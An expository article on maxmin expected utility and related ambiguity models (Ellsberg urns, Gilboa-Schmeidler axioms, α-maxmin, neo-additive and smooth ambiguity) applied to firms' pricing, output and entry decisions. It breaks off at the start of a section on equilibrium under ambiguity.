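# Maxmin expected utility in models of competition, pricing and entry

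## What is maxmin expected utility?

Maxmin expected utility is a decision rule for someone who cannot settle on one probability for each event. The decision maker holds a set of probability distributions, works out each option's expected payoff under every distribution, and picks the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) sets out the axioms behind the rule, though economists usually cite the version published in 1989. Models of competition apply the rule to firms that must choose an output, a price or an entry date without knowing what rivals or customers will do.

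### Risk, ambiguity and the single prior

A roulette player faces risk, because the probabilities are known. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the decision maker cannot settle on one probability for each event. Frank Knight made much the same distinction in 1921. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) gives the example of a 70-year-old smoker who enters the same medical data into five online calculators of heart-disease risk and gets ten-year probabilities of 25, 25, 27, 50 and 53 per cent. The estimates differ this much even though heart disease is common and doctors have plenty of data on it. A firm has much less data for judging whether a particular rival will enter its market.

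The standard theory, subjective expected utility, treats a bet on roulette and a decision to enter a market in the same way. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they held one prior, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, and maximised expected utility under it. Utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome, and the curvature of the utility function captures their attitude to risk. Savage's axioms imply that such a prior exists but provide no method for choosing it. Gilboa and Marinacci regard this as the theory's weak point, because an arbitrarily chosen prior is a poor basis for an important decision. Expected-profit models of competition apply Savage's approach to firms. Each firm holds one prior and maximises expected profit, and the modeller usually assumes that the prior is correct in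 equilibrium.

### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that no single prior can explain. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather bet on the urn with the known contents. If those choices reflected probabilities, red and black from the unknown urn would each have a probability below one half, so the two would not add up to one.

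Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

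People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. Under a single prior P, preferring I means P(red) > P(black). Preferring IV means P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red). No prior satisfies both inequalities, whatever the size of the prize. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that the ranking of two options should not depend on the payoff in a state where both pay the same. The two pairs of bets differ only on yellow, where I and II both pay nothing and III and IV both pay $100.

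Ellsberg's evidence was informal, consisting of answers to hypothetical questions. Some respondents, including Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, followed the axioms, while others, including Savage, violated them and stood by their choices after reflection. Siniscalchi notes in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that later experiments found similar patterns.

According to Ellsberg, people's choices depend on how much information they have, how reliable it is and whether the sources agree. He listed the results of research and development and "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent" among the cases likely to seem ambiguous, and both matter to firms.

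A set of priors accounts for the choices. It contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 between black and yellow in any way. The last column of the table shows the lowest probability of winning each bet under these priors, and a person who chooses the bet with the higher value picks I over II and IV over III. To explain these choices, the rule has to use each bet's lowest expected payoff. A person who looked only at the worst possible outcome would be indifferent among all four bets, as Ellsberg pointed out, because each can pay nothing.

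### States, acts and a product launch

The formal theory starts from a set S of states, each describing everything relevant that the decision maker does not control. Exactly one state is true. An act f assigns an outcome f(s) to each state s. Gilboa and Schmeidler, following a 1963 framework by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, let these outcomes be lotteries with known odds, so a choice can involve both ambiguity about the state and ordinary risk once the state is determined. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state.

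Lotteries make it possible to mix acts. For a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αf + (1−α)g gives, in each state, the lottery f(s) with probability α and the lottery g(s) with probability 1−α. With finitely many states, a utility function u and a set C of priors, the maxmin value of an act is

V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) u(f(s)).

The prior at which the minimum falls is the worst-case prior for that act. Different acts can have different worst-case priors.

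Suppose a firm can launch a product that pays 10 if a rival stays out of the market and −5 if the rival enters, and that utility equals profit. The firm thinks the probability of entry, p, lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected payoff is 10(1−p) − 5p = 10 − 15p, which falls as p rises, so the worst-case prior is p = 0.8 and the launch is worth −2. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the maxmin firm does not launch, even though it would expect 2.5 at p = 0.5.

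An accessory that fits the rival's product sells well only if the rival enters, so its payoffs are the reverse: −5 if the rival stays out and 10 if it enters.

| Option | Rival stays out | Rival enters | Expected, p = 0.2 | Expected, p = 0.5 | Expected, p = 0.8 | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 10 | −5 | 7 | 2.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Accessory | −5 | 10 | −2 | 2.5 | 7 | −2 |
| Half of each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
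| No launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The firm refuses the product or the accessory alone, because each is worth −2, but it accepts a half-and-half mixture, which is worth 2.5 whatever the rival does. In the formal theory, the mixture is a coin toss between the two lines. If profits are proportional to scale, the firm can also launch each line at half size. An even split has the highest maxmin value, but the value is positive whenever the product's share is between 2/9 and 7/9.

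A firm with a single prior would never refuse both, because it refuses the product only if p is at least 2/3 and the accessory only if p is at most 1/3.

The mixture is a hedge against ambiguity. Ellsberg's bettor can also hedge, by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black in the unknown urn, which gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Some theorists conclude that ambiguity need not trouble a rational person. Gilboa and Marinacci reply that urns are a special case, since most real problems lack this symmetry. For example, a firm can hedge against entry only if it has something like the accessory to sell.

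### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave six axioms that a person's choices must satisfy for the rule to describe them. In the axioms, f ≽ g means that f is at least as good as g, f ≻ g means that f is strictly better, and f ∼ g means that the person is indifferent between them. The numbers α and β always lie strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are consistent | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h |
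| Certainty-independence | Mixing two acts with the same constant act leaves their ranking alone | For constant h: f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1−α)h ≻ αg + (1−α)h |
| Continuity | No act is infinitely better or worse than another | If f ≻ g ≻ h, some α and β give αf + (1−α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1−β)h |
| Monotonicity | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall | If f(s) ≽ g(s) for every s, then f ≽ g |
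| Uncertainty aversion | Mixing two equally good acts never makes the person worse off | If f ∼ g, then αf + (1−α)g ≽ f |
| Non-degeneracy | The person is not indifferent to everything | f ≻ g for some f and g |

Four of these axioms are routine. The other two, certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion, together replace Anscombe and Aumann's independence axiom, which requires that mixing two acts with any third act preserve their ranking.

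The launch example violates that stronger axiom. No launch (0) beats the product (−2), but the ranking reverses when each is mixed half and half with the accessory. The product mixture is the hedge, worth 2.5, and the no-launch mixture is a half-size accessory, worth −1. The accessory offsets the product's exposure to entry, but not launching has no exposure to offset. A constant act cannot hedge anything, because it pays the same in every state. If the product and no launch are each mixed half and half with a sure payoff of 4, their values become 1 and 2, so no launch still ranks higher. Gilboa and Schmeidler also argue for limiting the axiom to constant acts on psychological grounds, because people can picture a mixture with a sure thing more easily than one with an arbitrary act and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

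Uncertainty aversion allows the firm to strictly prefer the mixture to either line alone, but rules out the opposite preference. Expected utility also satisfies this axiom, because it makes a mixture of two equally good acts exactly as good as either act. Gilboa and Marinacci report that the set of priors contains only one prior if and only if half-and-half mixtures of equally good acts are never strictly better than the acts themselves.

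### The representation theorem

The theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler is an equivalence. A person's preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u on lotteries and a non-empty, closed and convex set C of priors such that f ≽ g exactly when

min over P in C of ∫ u(f) dP ≥ min over P in C of ∫ u(g) dP.

The integral is the expected utility of the act under P, the same quantity as the sum above. The utility function is unique up to its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. The set C is unique if non-degeneracy also holds. If that axiom fails, u is constant and any set C represents the same preferences.

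"Closed and convex" means that C includes its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. This requirement does not restrict the firm's behaviour. A firm that considered only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 would make the same choices as one that considered every probability from 0.2 to 0.8, because expected payoff is linear in p and so is always lowest at one of the endpoints. Requiring convexity selects one of the many sets that would produce the same choices.

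The harder half of the proof runs from the axioms to the set, in five steps.

1. On constant acts, certainty-independence is the ordinary independence axiom for lotteries, so the classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplies the utility function u.
2. By continuity and monotonicity, every act f is exactly as good as some constant act. The utility of that constant act becomes the value of f.
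3. This value depends only on the list of utilities that f yields across the states. Call it I(a) for a list a. Certainty-independence implies that doubling every utility doubles I, and that adding a constant k to every utility adds k to I.
4. Uncertainty aversion implies I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b). If a and b have equal value, the inequality follows directly from the axiom. If they do not, add a constant to the lower one until they match, apply the axiom and take the constant away again.
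5. A function with these properties is a minimum of expectations. For each list b, a separating-hyperplane argument produces a prior whose expected value for b is exactly I(b) and whose expected value for any other list a is at least I(a). Collect these priors, add their averages and limits, and the result is C.

In the launch example, I(x, y) is the smaller of 0.8x + 0.2y and 0.2x + 0.8y, where x is the utility if the rival stays out and y the utility if it enters. The minimum is reached at the prior with p = 0.8 for the product and at the prior with p = 0.2 for the accessory. Another separation argument shows that the set of priors is unique. If two different sets represented the same preferences, some act would have a lower minimum expected utility under one set than under the other, and the two sets would then imply different rankings of that act and some constant act.

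### Where the set of priors comes from

The theorem derives C from the firm's choices. An observer could find the set by asking the firm how much simple bets are worth to it. Suppose the firm values a bet that pays 1 if the rival enters at 0.2, and also values a bet that pays 1 if the rival stays out at 0.2. The lowest probability of entry in C is then 0.2, and the highest is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the firm had a single prior, the two values would add up to 1.

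A set found in this way may differ from the set that the evidence permits. Gilboa and Marinacci stress that both information and taste shape the first set. Someone who bets on a coin as if heads had probability one half may know that the coin is fair, or may know nothing about it and not mind.

The most common complaint about the rule is that it looks "almost paranoid", in Gilboa and Marinacci's phrase. The complaint has force if C contains every distribution that the evidence allows, a use of the rule that Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2004) describe as extreme pessimism. The complaint has less force if C is whatever set fits the person's choices, since a moderately cautious person will have a small set.

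In *Attitude toward imprecise information*, Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2006) built a model that separates the two sets. The decision maker is told that the true distribution lies in a given set, then applies the maxmin rule to a set of their own, which can range from a single prior to the whole given set. Of two people with the same information, the one more averse to imprecision has the larger set. In a more specific version, the decision maker shrinks the given set towards its mean value. If the launching firm shrank the range from 0.2–0.8 to 0.35–0.65, the product's worst expected payoff would be 10 − 15 × 0.65 = 0.25, and the firm would launch on the same evidence. Other models keep the best estimate and use the pessimism weight γ to put only part of the weight on the worst case.

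A follower of Savage would object that this counts the bad cases twice, since a good estimate of the probabilities already includes them. Ellsberg wrote that objection in full and answered it on behalf of a cautious decision maker. This decision maker knows how little evidence supports the estimate and, when the stakes are high, prefers actions whose expected value does not depend much on which distribution is right. Ellsberg did not think either side had a conclusive argument.

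### Wald's rule and Savage's acts

The idea of guarding against the worst distribution is older than the axioms. The statistician Abraham Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, studied procedures that minimise the largest possible expected loss. MacTutor, an online history of mathematics archive, traces this line of work to Wald's 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions* and records a disagreement over how much it owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper on games. Wald recommended the rule for cases where a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. Minimising the largest expected loss is the same as maximising the smallest expected utility, so Gilboa and Schmeidler could present their axioms as a foundation for Wald's criterion. The interpretation differs, because Wald's set consists of the distributions that are possible in a given statistical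 problem. Minimax regret differs from both rules because it compares each payoff with the best attainable in the same state.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms rely on lotteries with known odds, which a manager choosing a price rarely faces. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000) avoided such lotteries in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*. They used Savage's acts, which assign each state a prize, such as a sum of money, rather than a lottery. Without lotteries there are no mixtures, so they used a measuring device called a standard sequence to establish when one prize lies halfway between two others in utility.

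Suppose a bet pays one prize if event A occurs and another if it does not. If the prize on A is replaced by a worse one, the prize outside A must rise by some amount to make up for the loss. The same comparison can then be repeated from this higher prize, with the same two prizes on A. Each rise compensates for the same loss, so the successive prizes outside A are equally spaced in utility. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues used such sequences to restate certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion purely in terms of prizes. From seven axioms they derived the same maxmin rule, again with a unique set of priors, so the rule does not depend on the coin tosses in the original framework.

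### Terms from the theory of competition

For a firm in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, the uncertain state is often what another firm will do. Economists usually analyse such a market by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a list of choices, one for each firm, such that no firm could do better by changing only its own choice. Each firm in effect forecasts its rivals correctly and responds as well as it can. The definition does not allow a firm to hold several priors about its rivals' choices, so models of ambiguity have to modify it.

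In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities, and the market price adjusts until buyers take everything on offer. Suppose two firms each have a cost of 10 per unit and the price is 100 minus total output. If the rival produces q₂, a firm maximises its profit by producing q₁ = (90 − q₂)/2, which economists call its best response. Both firms are playing their best responses when each produces 30. The price is then 40 and each firm earns a profit of 900.

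In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices and sell as much as customers demand at those prices. If two firms sell identical goods at the same unit cost, each gains by slightly undercutting the other while the price is above cost, so the equilibrium price equals cost. Undercutting wins fewer customers when the goods differ. Suppose a firm sells 50 − p₁ + 0.5p₂ units when it charges p₁ and its rival charges p₂, with a unit cost of 10 as before. Its best response is p₁ = 30 + 0.25p₂, and in equilibrium both firms charge 40.

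The two examples differ in how a firm reacts to its rival. If the Cournot rival raises its output from 30 to 40, the firm cuts its own from 30 to 25. Such choices are called strategic substitutes, because a firm wants to do less when its rival does more. If the Bertrand rival raises its price from 40 to 60, the firm raises its own from 40 to 45, which makes the prices strategic complements. These terms describe the firms' reactions, not whether buyers see the goods as substitutes, which they do in both examples. Quantities are usually strategic substitutes and prices usually strategic complements, though some demand curves reverse the pattern.

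## What does the pessimism parameter measure?

The 1989 theorem has no pessimism parameter. It gives the decision maker only a utility function and a set of priors. Economists who model competition usually want a single number they can vary while holding the firm's forecast of its rivals fixed. They get one either by restricting the set of priors to a simple family or by changing the maxmin rule.

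A firm may act cautiously because it knows little about its rival, or because it dislikes acting on so little knowledge. Decision theorists call the first perceived ambiguity and the second ambiguity attitude. The set of priors may reflect both, so its size alone does not show why a firm is cautious.

### A best estimate and a worst case

Suppose the firm has a best estimate π of the probabilities but does not fully trust it. Its set of priors contains every mixture (1−γ)π + γq, where q can be any distribution over the states and γ is the pessimism weight. Statisticians call this a contaminated prior. Under one such mixture, the expected utility of an act f is

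(1−γ) E_π[u(f)] + γ E_q[u(f)].

Only the second term depends on q. An average of payoffs cannot be lower than the lowest payoff, and it equals the lowest payoff when q puts all its probability on the state where f does worst. The maxmin value is therefore

V(f) = (1−γ) E_π[u(f)] + γ min over s of u(f(s)).

In the launch example, a best estimate of 0.5 for the probability of entry and a γ of 0.6 give the range 0.2–0.8. The launch is worth 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −2, as before. Lowering γ to 0.3 narrows the range to 0.35–0.65 and raises the value to 0.25. The firm launches whenever γ is below 1/3.

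With two states, every range of probabilities has this form, but with three or more the form is restrictive. It cannot explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's bets on an urn with red, black and yellow balls. All four bets can pay nothing, so the γ term is the same for each and the bettor ranks them by π alone, but no single prior is consistent with the usual choices. Contamination makes the probability of every colour uncertain, including that of red, which the bettor knows.

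The formula is also sensitive to the list of states. Suppose the modeller adds a price war in which the product loses 30, and π gives it probability zero. The expected payoff under π is still 2.5, but at γ = 0.3 the value of the launch falls from 0.25 to −7.25. γ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the worst payoff it multiplies. In an oligopoly model, that payoff depends on the largest output or the lowest price that the modeller allows the rival to choose.

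### Neo-additive beliefs

Some firms are hopeful about what they do not know. To allow for this, Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant axiomatised a rule in 2007 that adds an optimism weight λ on the best payoff. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2007), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, apply it to games between firms. If M is the best payoff that an act can yield and m the worst, the act's value is

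V(f) = (1−γ−λ) E_π[u(f)] + λM + γm,

where γ and λ are at least 0 and add up to at most 1.

The rule comes from a theory in which beliefs need not add up like probabilities. The firm gives an event A the weight λ + (1−γ−λ)π(A), unless A is impossible (weight 0) or certain (weight 1). To value an act, the firm ranks the states from best payoff to worst and weights each payoff by the amount its state adds to the weight of the states ranked above it. Each state therefore receives (1−γ−λ) times its probability under π, and the best state also receives λ and the worst also receives γ. The weights behave like probabilities except at these two extremes, which is why they are called "neo-additive", short for "non-extremal outcome additive". With ten states, specifying them takes 11 numbers, while a general non-additive belief takes about a thousand.

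Several familiar rules are special cases. The last column applies them to the launch with π = 0.5.

| Weights | Rule | Value of the launch |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0, λ = 0 | Expected utility under π | 2.5 |
| γ = 0.3, λ = 0 | Maxmin expected utility with a contaminated prior | 0.25 |
| γ = 0.3, λ = 0.1 | Neo-additive belief with some optimism | 1 |
| γ = 0.75, λ = 0.25 | Hurwicz criterion, which uses only the best and worst payoffs (γ + λ = 1) | −1.25 |
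| γ = 1, λ = 0 | Pure maximin, which uses only the worst payoff | −5 |
| γ = 0, λ = 1 | Maximax, which uses only the best payoff | 10 |

When λ = 0, the value is the contamination formula, so the rule is a case of maxmin expected utility. This is no longer true when λ is above 0 and there are at least three states. Suppose that rival A enters, rival B enters or neither does, each with probability 1/3 under π. One accessory earns 10 only if A enters, and another earns 10 only if B enters. With γ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, each accessory is worth 0.6 × 10/3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. A mixture of half of each earns 5 if either rival enters, so it is worth 0.6 × 10/3 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5. The mixture is worth less than either accessory alone, which violates the uncertainty aversion axiom. With only two states, a firm with λ no larger than γ still behaves like a maxmin firm. For instance, the firm in the table that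 values the launch at 1 acts as if the probability of entry lay between 0.4 and 0.6.

Eichberger and colleagues interpret 1−γ−λ as the firm's confidence in its estimate and γ + λ as the ambiguity it perceives. How the firm divides this total between the worst and the best payoff reflects its attitude to ambiguity. A maxmin firm has λ = 0, so γ measures the ambiguity it perceives, and it puts all of that weight on the worst payoff. If a higher γ changes the firm's output or price, the change can be attributed equally well to more pessimism or to less confidence in the estimate.

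Choices between bets can reveal both weights. In the example with two rivals, a bet that pays 1 if A enters is worth 0.3, and so is the same bet on B. A bet that pays 1 if either enters is worth 0.5. The two separate bets are together worth 0.1 more than the joint bet, and this difference is λ. A bet on A entering is worth 0.3 and a bet on A not entering is worth 0.5. These two values always add up to 1 + λ − γ. Here they add up to 0.8, so γ is 0.3.

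*Obvious representations* (Hartmann and Baccelli, 2025) provides a new axiomatisation that makes such tests easier. For each act, the experimenter finds the probability p that makes the person indifferent between the act and a lottery that gives the act's best outcome with probability p and its worst outcome otherwise. The neo-additive rule implies simple equations between these probabilities. For the launch with γ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, p is 0.4. Hartmann and Baccelli caution against reading p as a belief about the states, because p varies with the act.

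### α-maxmin and its identification problem

The α-maxmin rule drops the special shape of the set. It takes any closed and convex set C of priors and averages the worst and best expected payoffs:

V(f) = α min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] + (1−α) max over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

Maxmin expected utility is the case α = 1. A neo-additive belief is the case where C is a contaminated prior with total weight γ + λ and α = γ/(γ + λ).

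Economists differ on whether α is the weight on the worst case or the best. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, puts α on the worst case, as above, but Hartmann and Baccelli put it on the best. They also use γ for the share of the ambiguity weight that goes to the best outcome, nearly the reverse of its meaning here. If a firm thinks the probability of an event lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and has α = 0.75, a bet that pays 1 on the event is worth 0.3 if α weights the worst case and 0.7 if it weights the best. Setting α = 1 in a paper's formula shows which convention the paper follows.

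Many economists read C as perceived ambiguity and α as attitude, but choices do not determine the two separately. Consider a bet that pays x if an event occurs and y if it does not, with x at least as large as y. A firm with the range 0.3–0.7 and α = 1 values it at 0.3x + 0.7y. A firm with the range 0.1–0.9 and α = 0.75 values it at

0.75(0.1x + 0.9y) + 0.25(0.9x + 0.1y) = 0.3x + 0.7y.

The same holds, with the weights reversed, when y is larger. The two firms agree on every bet on the event, although judging by α, one seems much more pessimistic than the other. Other pairs give the same values.

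| Range of probabilities | α | Value of a bet that pays 1 on the event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2–0.8 | 0.83 | 0.3 |
| 0.1–0.9 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 0–1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Ellsberg's three-colour urn has the same problem, as Siniscalchi (2005) showed in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*. The maxmin rule with a probability of black between 1/6 and 1/2 implies the same choices as α = 0.75 with a probability of black between 0 and 2/3, the full range that the urn's instructions allow.

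Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU*, worked out exactly which pairs describe the same preferences. Two pairs with different sets and weights α₁ < α₂, both above 1/2, do so when the set paired with α₁ is an expansion of the other by the factor (α₁ + α₂ − 1)/(2α₁ − 1). For weights of 0.75 and 1 the factor is 1.5, which stretches 0.3–0.7 to 0.1–0.9. We can infer from choices whether α is above or below 1/2, but little more. Hartmann gives axioms for each fixed α other than 1/2 and traces this ambiguity to those axioms. The values of α that fit given preferences form a closed interval, here 0.7 to 1, and the set of priors is unique only once α is fixed.

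The choice of pair does not affect a single decision with fixed information, but it matters when information changes. Suppose new evidence rules out probabilities below 0.2 and above 0.8. A firm with the range 0.3–0.7 and α = 1 has no reason to change its valuations. A firm with the range 0.1–0.9 and α = 0.75 now values the bet at 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35 instead of 0.3.

An example from Frick and colleagues, recast here in terms of entry, shows that learning can also lead two firms that value a bet equally to value it differently. A rival may stay out, open one shop or open many. One firm uses the maxmin rule and thinks the rival stays out with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. The other has α = 0.75 and thinks this probability is between 1/6 and 5/6. Both divide the remaining probability equally between one shop and many. Each assigns a value of 1/3 to a bet that pays 1 if the rival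 stays out. They then learn that the rival will not open many shops, and both update every prior by Bayes' rule. The bet is now worth 0.50 to the maxmin firm and 0.44 to the other.

### Attempts to separate ambiguity from attitude

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, tried to separate the two using only ordinary choices. They kept the 1989 axioms except uncertainty aversion. In their definition, a firm unambiguously prefers f to g if it still prefers f when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third act. Suppose a firm assigns a value of 0.3 to a bet that pays 1 if entry occurs, and the same value to the opposite bet. It prefers a sure 0.5 to the bet on entry. But when each is mixed half and half with the opposite bet, the bet on entry becomes a sure 0.5, while the sure 0.5 becomes a mixture worth only 0.4. The ranking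 reverses, which indicates that the firm perceives ambiguity about entry.

The rankings that never reverse determine a unique set of priors, and one act is unambiguously better than another when it has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set. Ghirardato and colleagues treat this set as the perceived ambiguity. The value of an act is then a weighted average of its worst and best expected utilities over the set, with a weight on the worst that may differ between acts. For a maxmin firm, the set is the one in the 1989 theorem and the weight is always 1, so on this account maxmin is extreme aversion to the ambiguity the firm perceives. The method's inventors acknowledge that it cannot be used to identify a firm that notices ambiguity and ignores it. They also acknowledge that it treats every violation of the independence axiom as a response to ambiguity, even though people also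 violate that axiom when they know the odds.

Ghirardato and colleagues proposed a further axiom to make the weight the same for every act, as α-maxmin requires. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) then showed in *The α-MEU model* that with finitely many states, an α-maxmin decision maker satisfies the full set of axioms only if α is 0 or 1. The firm above illustrates why, since all the pairs in the table of ranges imply the same choices and therefore the same reversals, so the method always returns the range 0.3–0.7 and a weight of 1. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues also found an example with a continuum of states that satisfies the axioms, so the result does not rule out every model in which a rival chooses from a continuous range of outputs or prices.

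In a later model by Gajdos and colleagues, an observer also knows which set of distributions the decision maker received, and can attribute the rest to attitude. If the decision maker shrinks that set towards its centre, the value of an act is ε times the worst expected utility over the given set plus 1−ε times the expected utility at the centre. If the given set contains every distribution, this is the contamination formula with equal probabilities as the best estimate. The model completely separates the information from attitude, but only where the information comes as a set of probabilities. An experimenter can provide such a set for an urn, but a firm rarely receives one for a rival's plans.

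Hill (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*, measures the firm's own beliefs by comparing them with urns whose contents are partly known. Suppose a manager is indifferent between betting on entry and betting on red from an urn of 100 red and blue balls with at least 10 of each colour, and also between betting against entry and betting on blue. The manager then treats entry as having a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Comparing that urn with one whose contents are fully known gives α. If the manager values the bet on red the same as a known 30 per cent chance of winning, α is 0.75. The method identifies both the set of probabilities and α except in special cases, such as α = 1/2, where a bet has the same value for every probability range centred on one half.

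Hill's approach assumes that a person has the same attitude to urns as to other events. Ghirardato and colleagues cite an experiment by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky in which pedestrians in Berkeley would pay about $41 for bets on San Francisco's temperature but only about $25 for bets on Istanbul's. Part of that gap may reflect a dislike of unfamiliar subjects. If managers feel the same way about unfamiliar rivals, a comparison with urns would count that dislike as perceived ambiguity.

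Frick and colleagues ask the decision maker for two rankings. One covers every pair of acts and records what the person chooses when forced to. The other includes only the comparisons that the person considers uncontroversial. Suppose two firms both value a bet that pays 1 if entry occurs at 0.3, and each must choose between the bet and a sure 0.2. Both would choose the bet. The firm with the range 0.3–0.7 would consider that choice uncontroversial, but the firm with the range 0.1–0.9 would not, because the bet might be worth only 0.1. Together, the two rankings determine both the set of priors and α, provided the set has more than one prior. An experimenter might elicit the uncontroversial ranking by charging a small fee for the right to revise a choice, an idea that Frick and colleagues take from Igor Kopylov. Market data contain only the forced choices.

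Another approach is to assume the shape of the set. The neo-additive rule does this, which is why γ and λ can be identified from bets alone. In Gul and Pesendorfer's (2015) Hurwicz expected utility, the set contains every prior that agrees with a given one on certain events. *Testing Hurwicz Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Grant and Yang, 2023) derives a two-parameter version that separates perceived ambiguity from aversion to it, and tests the theory in two experiments. The separation depends on the assumed shape being right. Applied theorists can avoid this problem by specifying the set themselves. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) does so and then varies α, which has a clear meaning there because the set is an assumption of the model rather than inferred from choices.

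### The smooth ambiguity model

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a different rule in 2005. The decision maker holds a belief μ about which prior is correct, and values an act at

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_P[u(f)])].

The inner expectation is the act's expected utility under one prior P, and the outer expectation averages over priors. The belief μ represents perceived ambiguity, and the curvature of φ represents the attitude toward it. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected utility under the average prior. If φ is concave, priors under which the act does badly count for more. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) uses −φ″/φ′ as the coefficient of ambiguity aversion. As this coefficient grows without bound, the rule approaches maxmin.

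Suppose the launching firm thinks that the probability of entry is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances, so its expected payoff is either 7 or −2. With φ(x) = −exp(−ax), the coefficient is a. The launch is as good as a sure payoff of 2.5 when a is close to 0, 1.52 when a = 0.1, and −1.31 when a = 1. As a rises further, the equivalent sure payoff approaches the maxmin value of −2. Unlike the maxmin value, which depends only on the worst prior, it depends on every prior.

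In exchange, the modeller has to specify a probability for each prior, which is difficult if the firm lacked the evidence to settle on a prior in the first place. The modeller also needs a way to separate perception from attitude using observed choices. According to *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026), Tommaso Denti and Luciano Pomatto provided one in 2022, with axioms under which preferences uniquely determine the model's parameters. In *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, Ozbek (2026) extends such a model to people whose perception of ambiguity varies with how good an act is overall. Choices still identify perception at each level of utility, but the measured attitude function can differ between levels even if the person's attitude does not.

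## What is an equilibrium when firms are unsure how their rivals will act?

In a Nash equilibrium, each firm responds optimally to a correct forecast of its rival's choice. A firm that faces ambiguity about its rival has no single forecast to respond to, so economists have dropped the requirement that firms fully trust their forecasts, while still requiring them to respond optimally.

A firm may know demand and everyone's costs but be unsure what its rival will do. Or it may know what price the rival would charge at each level of cost, but not what the rival's cost is. Ambiguity about the rival's choice is harder to model than ambiguity about facts such as cost, because an equilibrium is supposed to determine that choice.

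### The first definitions

Dow and Werlang (1994), in *Nash Equilibrium Under Knightian Uncertainty*, defined an equilibrium for two players whose beliefs about each other need not add up like probabilities. They proved that one exists for any degree of uncertainty aversion.

They also showed that a player may choose the action whose worst payoff is highest even when that action is not rationalisable, meaning that no chain of reasoning that uses ordinary probabilities and assumes rational opponents could justify it. In the launch example, launching nothing is such an action if the firm cannot combine the two products, because no single prior would lead it to refuse both.

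Dow and Werlang also showed that the standard backward reasoning about a prisoners' dilemma played twice can fail when the players face ambiguity about each other. Suppose two firms twice choose between a high price and a low one. The low price is always more profitable for a firm in a single round, although both firms would earn more if both kept prices high. The standard argument starts with the last round, in which both firms will choose the low price whatever happened before, so neither gains by keeping its price high in the first.

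*Non-Additive Beliefs and Game Theory* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 1994) proves that a similar two-player equilibrium exists. It also finds that, for a simple class of beliefs, this equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as the uncertainty disappears. *Non-additive Beliefs and Strategic Equilibria* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2000) extends Dow and Werlang's definition to any number of players. *Ambiguous Games* (Marinacci, 2000) proves a general existence result for a model with an extra function that sets how strongly ambiguity affects the players. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (Crespi, Radi and Rocca, 2020) notes that Marinacci's model allows for optimists as well as pessimists.

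### Equilibrium under ambiguity

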